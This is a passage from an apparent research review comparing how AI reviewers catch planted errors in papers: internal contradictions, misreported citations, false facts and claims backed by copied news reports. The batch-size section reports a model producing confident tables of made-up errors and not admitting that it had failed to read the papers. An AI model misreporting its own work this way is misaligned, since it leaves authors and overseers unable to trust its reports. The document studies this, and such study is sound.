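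| Reviewer | Errors | One pass | Sections with memory | Sections without memory | Specialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All | 35% | 48% | 46% | 57% |
| | Cross-section | 54% | 57% | 46% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All | 54% | 61% | 55% | 70% |
| | Cross-section | 50% | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | All | 68% | 70% | 65% | 81% |
| | Cross-section | 64% | 67% | 61% | 74% |

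Cross-section errors were not consistently harder to find. Claude found them slightly or clearly more often than errors in general, while Gemini and GPT-5 found them a little less often. Claude's results are not directly comparable with those of the other two models, because o4-mini planted the errors Claude reviewed and GPT-5 planted the errors the others reviewed.

Removing the global memory reduced detection of cross-section errors by 10 points for Claude, 7 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Detection across all errors fell less for each model. This is consistent with reviewers missing some contradictions because they no longer have the other passage available.

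More surprisingly, reviewers without the memory still reported 46% to 61% of the cross-section errors, even though they read each section in isolation and these errors supposedly require another section to detect. The altered sentences may have looked suspicious by themselves, or the matching judge may have accepted complaints that identified the right sentence for the wrong reason. A reviewer can apparently get credit for many contradictions without comparing the two passages.

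Errors were not always easier to find when the evidence was in the document. With section-by-section reading and global memory, all three reviewers caught a larger share of fabricated references than of cross-section errors. GPT-5 caught 84% of the fabricated references and 67% of the cross-section errors. Distorted claims, which often exaggerate what the paper shows without plainly contradicting it, were harder to catch, and GPT-5 caught 54% of them.

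Errors in the abstract were the hardest to find. This seems to conflict with the high detection rates that Teo and colleagues found for main claims, which abstracts usually contain. But Teo and colleagues planted outright contradictions, whereas an altered abstract in the other study might only overstate the results.

A short review will leave out errors that the same model would include in a longer list. In a separate test, Tu and colleagues gave models single sections that contained 1.1 planted errors on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 46% of the errors when it could report only one and 82% when it could report any number, but the share of its findings that matched a planted error fell from 51% to 21%. Some of the other findings may have been real faults in the original papers, but the author would still have to check them all.

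Models have also missed many inconsistencies that experts inserted into long technical documents. In an experiment reported in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering and colleagues, 2025) and cited in *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), the strongest model found 64% of them. People who checked the other passages the models had flagged judged that a large majority contained real errors.

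### Which contradictions reviewers miss

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and kept the evidence against each error in the paper. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. With an ordinary reviewing prompt, they caught 12.1% of the errors on average. Detection varied greatly with the kind of contradiction.

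Pixtral and Qwen did best on invalid statistical claims, such as "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". That result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and a reader can see the conflict within one sentence. Given only the text, Pixtral caught 67% of these claims and Qwen caught 28%. Pixtral caught 36% of numbers that conflicted with the results section or a table, and Qwen caught 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

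Distance between the passages explains at most part of this, since Pixtral still caught over a third of the conflicting numbers. Pixtral's lead over Qwen also calls for some caution because the same model proposed the errors and later judged which reviews caught them, although one human check matched 92% of 63 judgments.

The models' odds of catching an error were about 1.5 times higher when they received only the text than when they also received the figures. Neither model reliably checked a false description of a figure against the figure. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had not received.

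When Alharbi explicitly told the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the images, the average detection rate rose, but only to 22.2%. So without the instruction, the models had missed some errors they were able to find. Both models are considerably older and weaker than current ones, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current reviewer would catch.

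### Are plausible errors missed most?

Parekh and colleagues address the question more directly and conclude that the model misses the most plausible corruptions most often. They planted three errors in each of 150 papers on supply chains or medicine and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them in 60 of these papers. One error was an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". Another reversed a claim, for example by changing "improvements" to "deteriorations". The third was a spelling mistake, such as "efficency".

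Their conclusion rests on the 12 papers in which the model's search worked reasonably well. The model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 spelling mistakes. If it were equally good at finding absurd phrases and reversed claims, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 40% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.40). In addition, 8 of the 12 absurd phrases were "dolphin choir", and a model that had noticed it once could more easily find it again in the same batch.

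The three types also don't correspond to plausible and implausible falsehoods. A spelling mistake makes no false claim. A reversed claim may read naturally but often conflicts with other passages in the paper, and the researchers did not separate the reversals that conflicted from those that didn't. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a reviewer handles contradictions better than plausible falsehoods. Across all 60 papers, the model found 8 reversed claims and 6 spelling mistakes, so reversals were not the type it missed most.

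A much larger effect appeared when the model had more papers to check.

| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large batches | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the large batches, the model returned orderly tables of errors with page numbers, supposed original wording and explanations, instead of reporting that it had failed to process the papers. It made up many of the errors, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which appeared in none of the papers but resembled the absurd phrases it had been asked to find.

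Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the amount of material but acknowledge that the model may have failed to retrieve the text, since it received web addresses instead of the papers. Their batch sizes make the amount of material a less convincing explanation. The model found 15 of 21 errors in one "small" batch of seven papers, but never more than 2 of 24 in the "large" batches, which had eight papers each. One additional paper is unlikely to explain such a difference, although the longer series of requests might. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to give the model the full text directly and vary only the number of papers.

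Whatever the cause, this kind of invention is easy to catch. Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the original document for every passage a reviewer claims to have found there. A text search would have shown that the telepathic squirrel was not in the document.

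## False statements about a cited source

A paper can misreport another paper without contradicting itself. For example, version (c) of the trial report gives the earlier trial's relapse rate as 24% instead of 18%.

Such errors are common in published work. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which people checked about 32,000 quotations in medical writing against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. In one case, the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, but the paper citing it reported 42 patients. The 16.9% includes references to a review article in place of the original study, which not everyone would call an error, and rates vary widely between studies. The error rate has not fallen since the 1980s. Huang, Zhang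 and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, cite similar rates from other fields, including nearly 20% in eight psychology journals and 25% in a sample of 250 citations from journals such as Nature and Science. Most of the medical articles had passed peer review, so human reviewers let many of these errors through as well.

*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misreported sources from fabricated references. A reviewer can expose a fabricated reference just by searching for the title and finding no such paper, but to catch a misreported source, the reviewer must also find out what the paper says. GPT-5's success with the fabricated references that Tu and colleagues planted is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch a wrong finding attributed to a real paper.

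### Both kinds of error in the same papers

Zubeldia and colleagues planted both internal inconsistencies and false statements about cited papers in the same documents, so their experiment compares the two more directly than most. They used 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from 15 July 2026, none longer than 20 pages. All 30 appeared after the tested models' training cutoffs, though the models may well have seen many of the older papers the preprints cite.

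The researchers planted 357 errors, 177 in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning. Each paper received a subtle, a clear and a blatant error of each of four types: citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues. The one exception was an astrophysics paper with too few equations for the mathematical errors. These are some of the citation and numerical errors from the astrophysics papers:

| Grade | Citation error | Numerical error |
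|---|---|---|
| Subtle | A rate of 14.3% from a cited paper becomes 16.5% | A ratio of 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract, while the body keeps 0.34 |
| Clear | A cited finding about some forms of dark-matter annihilation loses that restriction | A sample of 290,000 galaxies becomes 29,000 in the body, while the abstract keeps 290,000 |
| Blatant | A cited upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons becomes a lower limit | A count of 14 dwarf galaxies becomes 140 in the abstract, while a table lists 14 |

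The numerical errors mostly conflict with another number in the same paper, and the citation errors mostly conflict with a different paper. In one exception, a subtle numerical error changed a count in a table from 47,279 galaxies to 47,269. The researchers list the abstract's total of about 290,000 as the conflicting figure, but that total is too rough for a difference of ten galaxies to contradict it.

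Some of the subtle citation errors may not be errors, because the program that accepted the edits never compared them with the cited papers. One edit removed the word "Schechter-like" from the description of a cited model. The shorter sentence is vaguer but still true, so a reviewer that passes it has not missed a false claim. The detection rates for subtle citation errors are therefore probably a little too low.

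Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Six were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run in a single call without tools under two different prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other, called "structured", gave nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Two more systems were Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, using Claude Opus 4.7 with the same two prompts. The ninth was Skepthical, built by Zubeldia and colleagues, which has a separate module for each of the four types of error and requires its citation module to open the cited papers. The other three were publicly available reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and two small open models.

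### Numerical errors and citation errors compared

The table gives the share of planted errors that each system caught. It leaves out the two small open models, which caught no citation errors and very few errors of other kinds.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics: numbers | Astrophysics: citations | Machine learning: numbers | Machine learning: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 80.0% | 22.2% | 80.0% | 28.9% |
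| GPT-5.5, structured | 79.5% | 18.2% | 91.1% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 55.8% | 9.3% | 55.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, structured | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.4% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 13.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured | 57.8% | 11.1% | 57.8% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 42.2% | 8.9% | 42.2% | 15.6% |
| Claude Code, structured | 91.1% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
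| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 53.3% | 8.9% | not run | not run |
| Skepthical | 80.0% | 46.7% | 91.1% | 53.3% |

Every system in the table caught more numerical errors than citation errors, in both fields. With the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 79.5% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 18.2% of the citation errors. No system except Skepthical caught more than 26.7% of the citation errors in that field, although an additional run of GPT-5.5 with a shorter prompt caught 28.9%.

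Each field has only 45 citation errors, so catching one more changes a score by 2.2 percentage points, and small differences between systems mean little. The 61-point gap for GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance in which 15 papers the researchers chose, but it could still be specific to short preprints from one day in one field. A person checked the scoring for only one of the 30 papers, though the slight leniency this check suggested could not produce a gap of that size.

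The gap was smaller in the machine-learning papers. The same reviewer with the same prompt caught 57.8% of their citation errors, more than three times its rate in astrophysics, although it still had no access to the cited papers.

### Subtle errors inside the paper, blatant errors outside it

In the astrophysics papers, reviewers caught blatant citation errors much less often than subtle numerical ones, so subtlety alone probably doesn't explain why they missed citation errors. The next table gives averages over the reviewers in the previous table.

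| Errors | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: numbers | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Astrophysics: citations | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Machine learning: numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Machine learning: citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |

In astrophysics, the reviewers caught 53.6% of the subtle numerical errors, such as 0.35 in place of 0.34, but only 24.3% of the blatant citation errors, such as a reversed conclusion. In machine learning, the two rates were close, at 57.0% and 51.9%.

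This comparison is weakened because the researchers defined the grades separately for each type of error. A "blatant" citation error is a sentence that badly misrepresents its source, but the sentence can still sound right. In one astrophysics paper, a reference to earlier work on the Nuker model, a formula for how starlight is distributed in a galaxy, became a reference to "numerical Abel-transform inversions in triaxial stellar systems". The cited paper is not about such inversions, but few readers would suspect that from the sentence. A blatant citation error may therefore be just as plausible as a subtle numerical one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of plausibility from the effect of where the evidence is. It does show that reviewers often notice a discrepancy of 0.01 when both numbers are in the paper, and usually miss a gross misrepresentation when the evidence is outside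 it.

Detection of citation errors rises with severity in both fields. This may be partly because severe misrepresentations are easier to reject without the source. The upper limit in the table of examples is a well-known result in cosmic-ray physics, so a model might recognise the reversed version as false from its training. It could not tell from general knowledge whether a particular survey found 14.3% or 16.5%.

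Subtlety also affects detection when the evidence is inside the paper. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught all of the blatant numerical errors in astrophysics but only 42% of the subtle ones. The better reviewers, Skepthical and the structured versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, caught between 57% and 73% of all subtle errors across the four types. Typing mistakes can't account for these rates, because they fall under general errors, which made up only a quarter of the total.

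### When the model already knows the literature

Zubeldia and colleagues offer two explanations for why AI reviewers caught citation errors at a higher rate in machine learning. One is that a reviewer could catch more of the errors there without opening the cited paper, for example when a sentence credits a famous method to the wrong authors. They put 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors in this group, and 4 of the 45 astrophysics errors. The other is that the models know the machine-learning literature better.

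Together, the three models with the structured prompt caught 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning, a difference of 30.7 points. To see how much of this difference the first explanation accounts for, the researchers grouped the errors by whether a reader needs the cited paper to reject them. They then weighted each group's detection rate in machine learning by that group's share of the errors in astrophysics. This gives 39.6%, the rate the models would have reached in machine learning with the same mix of errors as astrophysics. The mix therefore explains 7.8 points, or about a quarter of the difference.

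The remaining three-quarters comes from the models detecting a larger share of the errors within each group, including those that supposedly require the cited paper. This is consistent with the models remembering what many machine-learning papers found. But Claude sorted the errors only once, and if it put some easily recognised ones in the wrong group, the mix of errors explains more than a quarter.

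Besides knowledge, the two fields differ in which model planted the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted them in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro in machine learning. In the FLAWS benchmark, the choice of planting model clearly affected how many errors reviewers found, and it could have done so here. Errors in the machine-learning papers were not much easier to find in general. With the structured prompt, the detection rate for numerical errors was only 12 points higher than in astrophysics for GPT-5.5 and 5 points higher for Claude Opus 4.7, and it was the same for Gemini. For citation errors, the rate was 40, 37 and 16 points higher. But Gemini may still have planted citation errors that were more obvious than Claude Sonnet's. To rule this out, both models would have to plant errors in both fields.

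The wider question of how much of a literature a model can recall without a source, and how reliably, also applies to claims with no citation.

### What a longer prompt can and cannot add

A reviewer might know that a cited claim is false but not report it because nobody asked it to check citations. The effect of the structured prompt gives some idea of how often this happens. In machine learning, the prompt raised the detection of citation errors by 44 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 29 for GPT-5.5 and 27 for Gemini. In astrophysics, it raised detection by 12 points for Claude and 7 for Gemini but lowered it by 4 for GPT-5.5, and only Gemini's change was statistically significant.

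These results suggest that the models had much of the information they needed for the machine-learning papers but did not use it, or did not report what they found, until the prompt included instructions to do so. The same instructions could help little in astrophysics because the models often lacked the relevant information. For numerical errors, where the evidence is in the paper, the prompt helped Claude and Gemini in both fields.

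The structured prompt raised the total detection rate across all four types of error. In astrophysics the gains were 25 points for Gemini, 17 for Claude and less than one for GPT-5.5, and in machine learning they were 40, 28 and 17 points respectively. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a shorter, 471-word prompt that names the four kinds of problem and gives a brief example of each. It accounted for most of the improvement, so much of the benefit comes from telling the reviewer what to look for. Citation errors in machine learning were an exception. Claude caught 13.3% of them with the one-sentence prompt, 36.4% with the 471-word prompt and 57.8% with the full structured prompt.

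With the short list, 17% to 27% of the three models' flags on clean copies of the astrophysics papers were false, compared with 3% to 6% with the full instructions and 1% to 9% with the one-sentence prompt. Most of the extra false flags were about mathematics. Across the stronger reviewers, the researchers' scoring procedure rejected 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but only 3% of flags about general issues.

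In the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the one-sentence prompt, of which 12 (9%) were false, and 69 flags with the full instructions, of which 9 (13%) were false. The false share rose because the total number of flags fell by a larger proportion than the number of false flags.

These shares are less certain than the detection rates, because a clean copy has no list of known errors to check flags against. The models that judged flags about general issues agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58, and no person checked their verdicts. For mathematics, Skepthical's own module decided which flags were false for every system in the comparison. If that module tends to reject valid objections, its mistakes partly explain the high false-flag shares for mathematics.

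### A tool on offer and a required step

Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers, but its records for the astrophysics runs contain no such downloads. With the structured prompt, it did write and run 21 longer Python scripts across those reviews, and it caught 91.1% of the numerical errors, compared with 79.1% when the same model worked in a single call without tools. It caught 26.7% of the citation errors, compared with 20.9% without tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and only read the paper and replied.

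A list of a reviewer's tools can mislead readers about what the reviewer checked. Claude Code had access to an archive of papers, so a reader might assume it had checked the citations, but its record of actions shows that it hadn't.

In Skepthical, the citation check is a fixed sequence of steps:

1. A model reads the paper and picks the most important statements that rely on a reference, one for every 10,000 characters of text and at most ten.
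2. Other models match each reference to an entry in arXiv, the preprint archive from which the module then downloads the cited paper.
3. Another model receives the statement and the cited paper, with instructions to use nothing else, and decides how well the paper supports the statement.
4. The first model picks up to three more statements that look suspicious, and the module checks them in the same way.

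Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, 20 percentage points more than Claude Code with the structured prompt. In machine learning it caught 53.3%, slightly fewer than Claude Code, but the difference was not significant. Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps when the model hasn't already learned the literature.

Skepthical also combines models from three companies, which can raise detection by itself. The researchers therefore had Claude check where the catches appeared in Skepthical's astrophysics reviews. Of the 21 citation errors Skepthical caught, 11 appeared in the citation module's section. The other ten appeared only in the rest of the review, which came from models that had not opened the cited papers. Ten out of 45 is 22%, close to the single models' rate in this field, so most of Skepthical's lead on citations probably comes from retrieval.

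Most of the module's misses were false statements it had never selected for checking. A paper of 60,000 characters gets at most nine checks, six in the first round and three in the second, but may make several dozen statements about other work. The module also can't check a source that isn't on arXiv, such as many books. So the 46.7% does not measure how well a model recognises a false statement when it has the source. For example, a module that checked half of the false statements and judged 90% of those correctly would catch only 45%.

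The researchers had an obvious interest in how Skepthical performed. They sensibly froze the tested version the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, but the four types of planted error correspond to its four modules, and its overall advantage depends on the system it is compared with. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 70.6% of all errors, while GPT-5.5 caught 61.3% with the structured prompt and 68.9% with the short list. The difference between 70.6% and 68.9% was not significant. Skepthical did catch significantly more of the citation errors in astrophysics than GPT-5.5 with the short list, 46.7% compared with 28.9%, and it made fewer false flags. On the clean astrophysics papers, 2.8% of its 106 flags were false, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 with the short list. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with the structured prompt cost about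 $0.55 and took two minutes.

*FactReview* (2026) offers some separate evidence for building retrieval into a reviewer. Its system checks a paper's claims against relevant literature and also runs the paper's code. When its developers tested each part's contribution, the literature check accounted for 14.6 percentage points of the detection rate. That check also covers claims that aren't about cited sources, so the gain may include other kinds of error.

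### Judging a claim with the source in hand

He and colleagues tested whether a model that has the cited paper can tell that a citation misreports it, which Skepthical's results leave unclear. They used real citations instead of planted errors. Three experts compared 1,444 statements from information science articles with the papers they cited and labelled each statement as accurate, a minor error or a major error. A minor error has some basis in the source but overstates it, for example by generalising a finding beyond the group studied. A major error gives a wrong value or interpretation, states the opposite of what the source found, or cites a source that doesn't discuss the claim.

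The system searches the cited paper for up to ten relevant sentences, and a model then chooses one of the three labels. The citing sentence often makes a poor search query. Suppose the trial report says, "Relapse rates of 24% in earlier work [7] show how badly patients need a new drug." Only the first half describes the earlier trial. If the system searches with the whole sentence, it may return passages about the need for new drugs instead of the table of relapses. He and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite each sentence before the search. The rewritten sentence keeps only what the reference is supposed to support, makes "the study" the subject, and joins separate claims with "and". In this example, the query would be something like "The study found a relapse rate of 24%."

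They scored the results with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A label's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the system's uses of that label that are right and R is the share of the citations deserving the label that receive it. A system that scores 0.90 on accurate citations, 0.55 on minor errors and 0.62 on major errors has a macro F1 of 0.69. Most citations are accurate, but a system can't get a high score just by calling them all accurate, because each label counts equally.

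The best fully automatic score was 0.69, which GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano both reached. When human experts rewrote the claim and picked the evidence, GPT-5-mini scored 0.75 and GPT-5-nano 0.72, so the models made many mistakes even when given the right sentences. The nine general language models averaged only 0.57 with human-chosen evidence, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.33.

The experts also sometimes disagreed with each other, so a perfect score is not a realistic standard. Most of the tested models were small, cheap versions, and larger ones might do better. But the test set had only 144 citations, the automatic scores come from the best of several set-ups tried on that same set, and the cited papers were among the most cited in their field, so they are more likely to have been in a model's training data.

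The quality of the evidence mattered more than the wording of the claim. Four search methods found on average 38%, 45%, 50% and 64% of the sentences that the experts had picked. Nine smaller models that He and colleagues trained for the task did no better with sentences from any of the first three methods than with only the cited paper's abstract. With sentences from the fourth, they did as well as with the experts' selection. A reviewer that has opened a source and found half of the relevant passages can truthfully report that it consulted the source, but it may therefore be no more reliable than one that has read only the abstract.

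Each citation cost about 1.2 US cents to check, so checking all 50 in a paper would cost about 60 cents. A reviewer could then check every citation instead of choosing which ones to check, the step that caused most of the misses by Skepthical's citation module. But it would also check the roughly 40 citations that are correct, and a classifier this imperfect would wrongly object to some of them.

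## False facts judged from the model's own knowledge

Version (d) of the trial report gives a wrong but believable year for the drug's approval and cites no source. A reviewer that doesn't search can only compare the year with what it learned in training. It may have learned the right year if the drug is famous, but if the drug is obscure, the wrong year may seem just as plausible. If the regulator approved the drug after the model's training ended, the reviewer may object even to the correct year, because its training data shows the drug still in trials.

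Uneven knowledge probably also explains why reviewers without access to the cited papers caught more citation errors in machine learning than in astrophysics. Experimenters who plant errors in papers often exclude false facts that a reader would have to look up, so most of the evidence in this section comes from news articles, medical answers and single claims.

### Errors modelled on newspaper corrections

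In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023 by type of error. Wrong names of people, places and organisations were the most common type, with 57 cases, and another 79 corrections concerned numbers, dates or units. The researchers then wrote programs that put similar errors into other Nikkei articles, for example by moving a date by a few years. The programs changed every occurrence of the chosen word so that the article would not contradict itself.

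The test set had 1,100 altered texts and 100 unaltered ones. GPT-5.4 received six worked examples and then marked the words it considered false, without access to any outside source. It reached an F1 score of 52.0%.

F1, the score that He and colleagues averaged over their three citation labels, here combines a precision of 78.7% (the share of the marked words that really were wrong) with a recall, or detection rate, of 38.8%. It always lies closer to the lower of the two values than a simple average does. For example, a reviewer that correctly marks one of 100 wrong words, and marks nothing else, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%. The average of these is about 50%, but the F1 is only 2%. GPT-5.4 therefore found fewer than two in five of the errors, even though its F1 was 52%.

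The next table shows the score for each type of error. The examples come from the Nikkei articles, and the scores come from a parallel test set that the researchers built from Wikinews. GPT-5.4's overall F1 on that set was 45.0%. The last column shows scores for Qwen3-Swallow-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on thousands of artificial errors.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-5.4 | Small trained model |
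|---|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude | SoftBank buys the chip designer ARM for 300 million yen, not 3 trillion | 70.2% | 60.5% |
| Unit or period | A distance of 200 miles, not 200 kilometres | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| Name | The 1994 World Cup takes place in Brazil, not the United States | 43.7% | 22.0% |
| Opposite | A price rises by 3.5%, when it fell | 41.2% | 33.6% |
| Characters in a personal name | A judo champion's name in other characters with the same pronunciation | 40.8% | 49.0% |
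| Number of the same length | A strike stops 29 plants, not 31 | 37.3% | 23.5% |
| Date | Apple unveils the iPhone in 2004, not 2007 | 34.0% | 16.0% |

A spelling check would not reveal the wrong World Cup host, number of plants or iPhone year, and the rest of the article doesn't necessarily contradict them. GPT-5.4 scored between 34% and 44% on these types of error. It did much better on wrong orders of magnitude, which are more like the two billion patients in version (e) of the trial report. A reviewer can reject a price of 300 million yen for ARM just by knowing that ARM is a large company, but it can't reject 2004 without knowing when Apple unveiled the iPhone. After training, the small model was nearly as good as GPT-5.4 at spotting wrong magnitudes and slightly better at spotting wrong characters, but far worse on names and dates, so practice in looking for errors apparently taught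 it few of the facts it lacked.

Iwamoto and colleagues also sorted the altered Nikkei texts by what a reader needs to detect the error. Both models did best when the surrounding text was enough to reveal it, as in an article where a chain "decreased" from 306 stores to 693. They did much worse when detection required knowledge of the world, as it did for most of the texts. Among those texts, wrong magnitudes and units were again easier to detect than other types of error. So even when the evidence is outside the text, reviewers find an error more easily if it is far from the truth.

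On 147 real errors from the corrections, GPT-5.4's F1 dropped to 16.9%. The researchers don't report precision and recall separately for this test, so the low score could come from missed errors, false flags or both. If precision stayed at 78.7%, the model found only about 9% of the wrong words. If recall stayed at 38.8%, only about 11% of its flags were right. Either result is poor, but these errors are hard to catch. Nikkei's staff missed all of them before publication, and many concern details that few people outside the story would know, such as whether a company's capital was 30 or 35 million yen.

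### Knowing that a claim is false and saying so

Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the models either lacked the necessary knowledge or didn't fully use it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on false statements from school and university subjects in five languages. In one condition, the models were asked directly whether the statement was true. In the others, a student wanted study resources about the statement or a professor wanted academic papers on it.

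Most of the models objected less often when the question was not about truth, although two Qwen models changed little. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the answers to students and professors contained some objection. The models were also more lenient when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. In 29.4% of the answers, they mixed objections with phrases that affirmed the false statement. A reviewer asked generally to assess a report might likewise pass over a wrong date that it would have rejected if asked about it. It could also object so mildly that the author doesn't realise there is an error.

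### Falsehoods graded by difficulty

The tests so far compare different kinds of error. A more direct way to study plausibility is to take false answers to the same kind of question and grade them by how convincing they are. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for medicine. A model wrote false answers to 10,000 questions about medical research. Three other models then saw each false answer next to the correct one, without the research itself, and chose the one that looked more accurate. False answers that fooled all three models were graded hard, those that fooled two were graded medium, and those that fooled only one were graded easy.

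The researchers then asked a range of models whether individual answers were false, with and without the research needed to answer the question. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Research supplied | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.947 | 0.880 | 0.811 |
| Average of nine smaller models | No | 0.674 | 0.517 | 0.412 |
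| Average of nine smaller models | Yes | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.716 |

This is one of the few experiments that vary both the difficulty of a falsehood and the reviewer's access to the evidence, and both made a difference. When given the research, GPT-4o did almost as well on the hard answers as it had done on the easy ones without it. But the hard answers were still harder than the easy ones when it had the research, so a lack of evidence was only part of the problem.

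The grades are an imperfect measure of plausibility, though. An answer could fool the three models because it sounded right or because they knew nothing about the subject. Their lack of knowledge would also explain why the research helped most with hard answers. All three are among the nine smaller models in the table, which lowers that group's scores on hard answers in particular.

Pandit and colleagues measured closeness to the truth separately. They generated 50 false answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared each group with the correct answer. Groups that fooled the models had an average similarity of 0.715 to the correct answer, and the others 0.696, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The difference is statistically significant but small, so closeness to the truth by this measure explains little of what makes a falsehood convincing. About three-quarters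 of the "false" answers also misinterpret the question. For example, one answer to whether vitamin C helps patients with sepsis is that the vitamin plays a role in immune function, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

These F1 scores also aren't comparable with those from the newspaper test, because F1 depends on how common errors are. If half the answers are false, a reviewer that flags every answer has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than GPT-4o's score on hard answers without the research. In a newspaper article with one wrong word, flagging everything would give an F1 close to zero.

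### Claims about people who do not exist

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used claims about invented people so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. A claim, such as where a person was born, counted as a truth if it matched the researchers' made-up records and a lie if it didn't. Four models had to answer "true" or "false" for 80 truths and 80 lies.

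The models accepted truths at nearly the same rate as lies in every condition, so they were simply rejecting whatever they didn't recognise. When they saw only the claim, they accepted at most 1% of the lies, so they would have scored almost perfectly on a test with no true claims.

The researchers then added short news reports that stated the claim, each from a different invented outlet. The table shows the share of lies each model accepted. For the last column, the model also received a note saying that all three reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

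| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models accepted most of the lies when given three identical copies of a report, although three copies contain no more information than one. Flash already accepted lies backed by a single report. Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% with one report to 76% with three copies, which could be due to chance, but it accepted every lie when the three reports used different words. This matters for reviewers that receive supporting articles along with a claim, because news outlets often copy each other. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 real articles were near-copies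 of an article from another outlet.

Pro followed the note most consistently, while the two small models practically ignored it. But Pro went too far. If three reprints count as one source, it should have treated them like a single report, and given a single report it accepted 64% of false claims. With the note, it accepted none of them and also rejected all the true claims. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim.

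Adding "unsure" as a third possible answer made it easier to see what the models didn't know. Pro then chose "unsure" for 89% of the lies when given one report, and for all of them when given three copies of the report and the note. It still accepted every lie when given three differently worded reports.

### True claims that contradict what the model learned

True claims that conflict with something a model learned are harder for it than unfamiliar ones. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tested phi4 and Llama 3.2 on such "legitimate updates". They took real facts that had a false alternative in an existing dataset and declared the alternative to be the new truth in a simulated world. They gave some claims a source sentence and told the model in the prompt that the source was correct.

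| Claim | Accepted by phi4 | Accepted by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Truth about an invented person, with source | 99% | 65% |
| Truth about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Update of a known fact, with source | 30% | 40% |
| Update of a known fact, no source | 4% | 1% |

The wrong-acceptance rates are low, but the false-alarm rate for unsourced truths about invented people is 100%. Both models also rejected most updates that came with a source. These rejections probably overstate the problem for real news, because the updates are false in the real world and a model may more readily accept that a country has a new minister than that a long-settled fact has changed.

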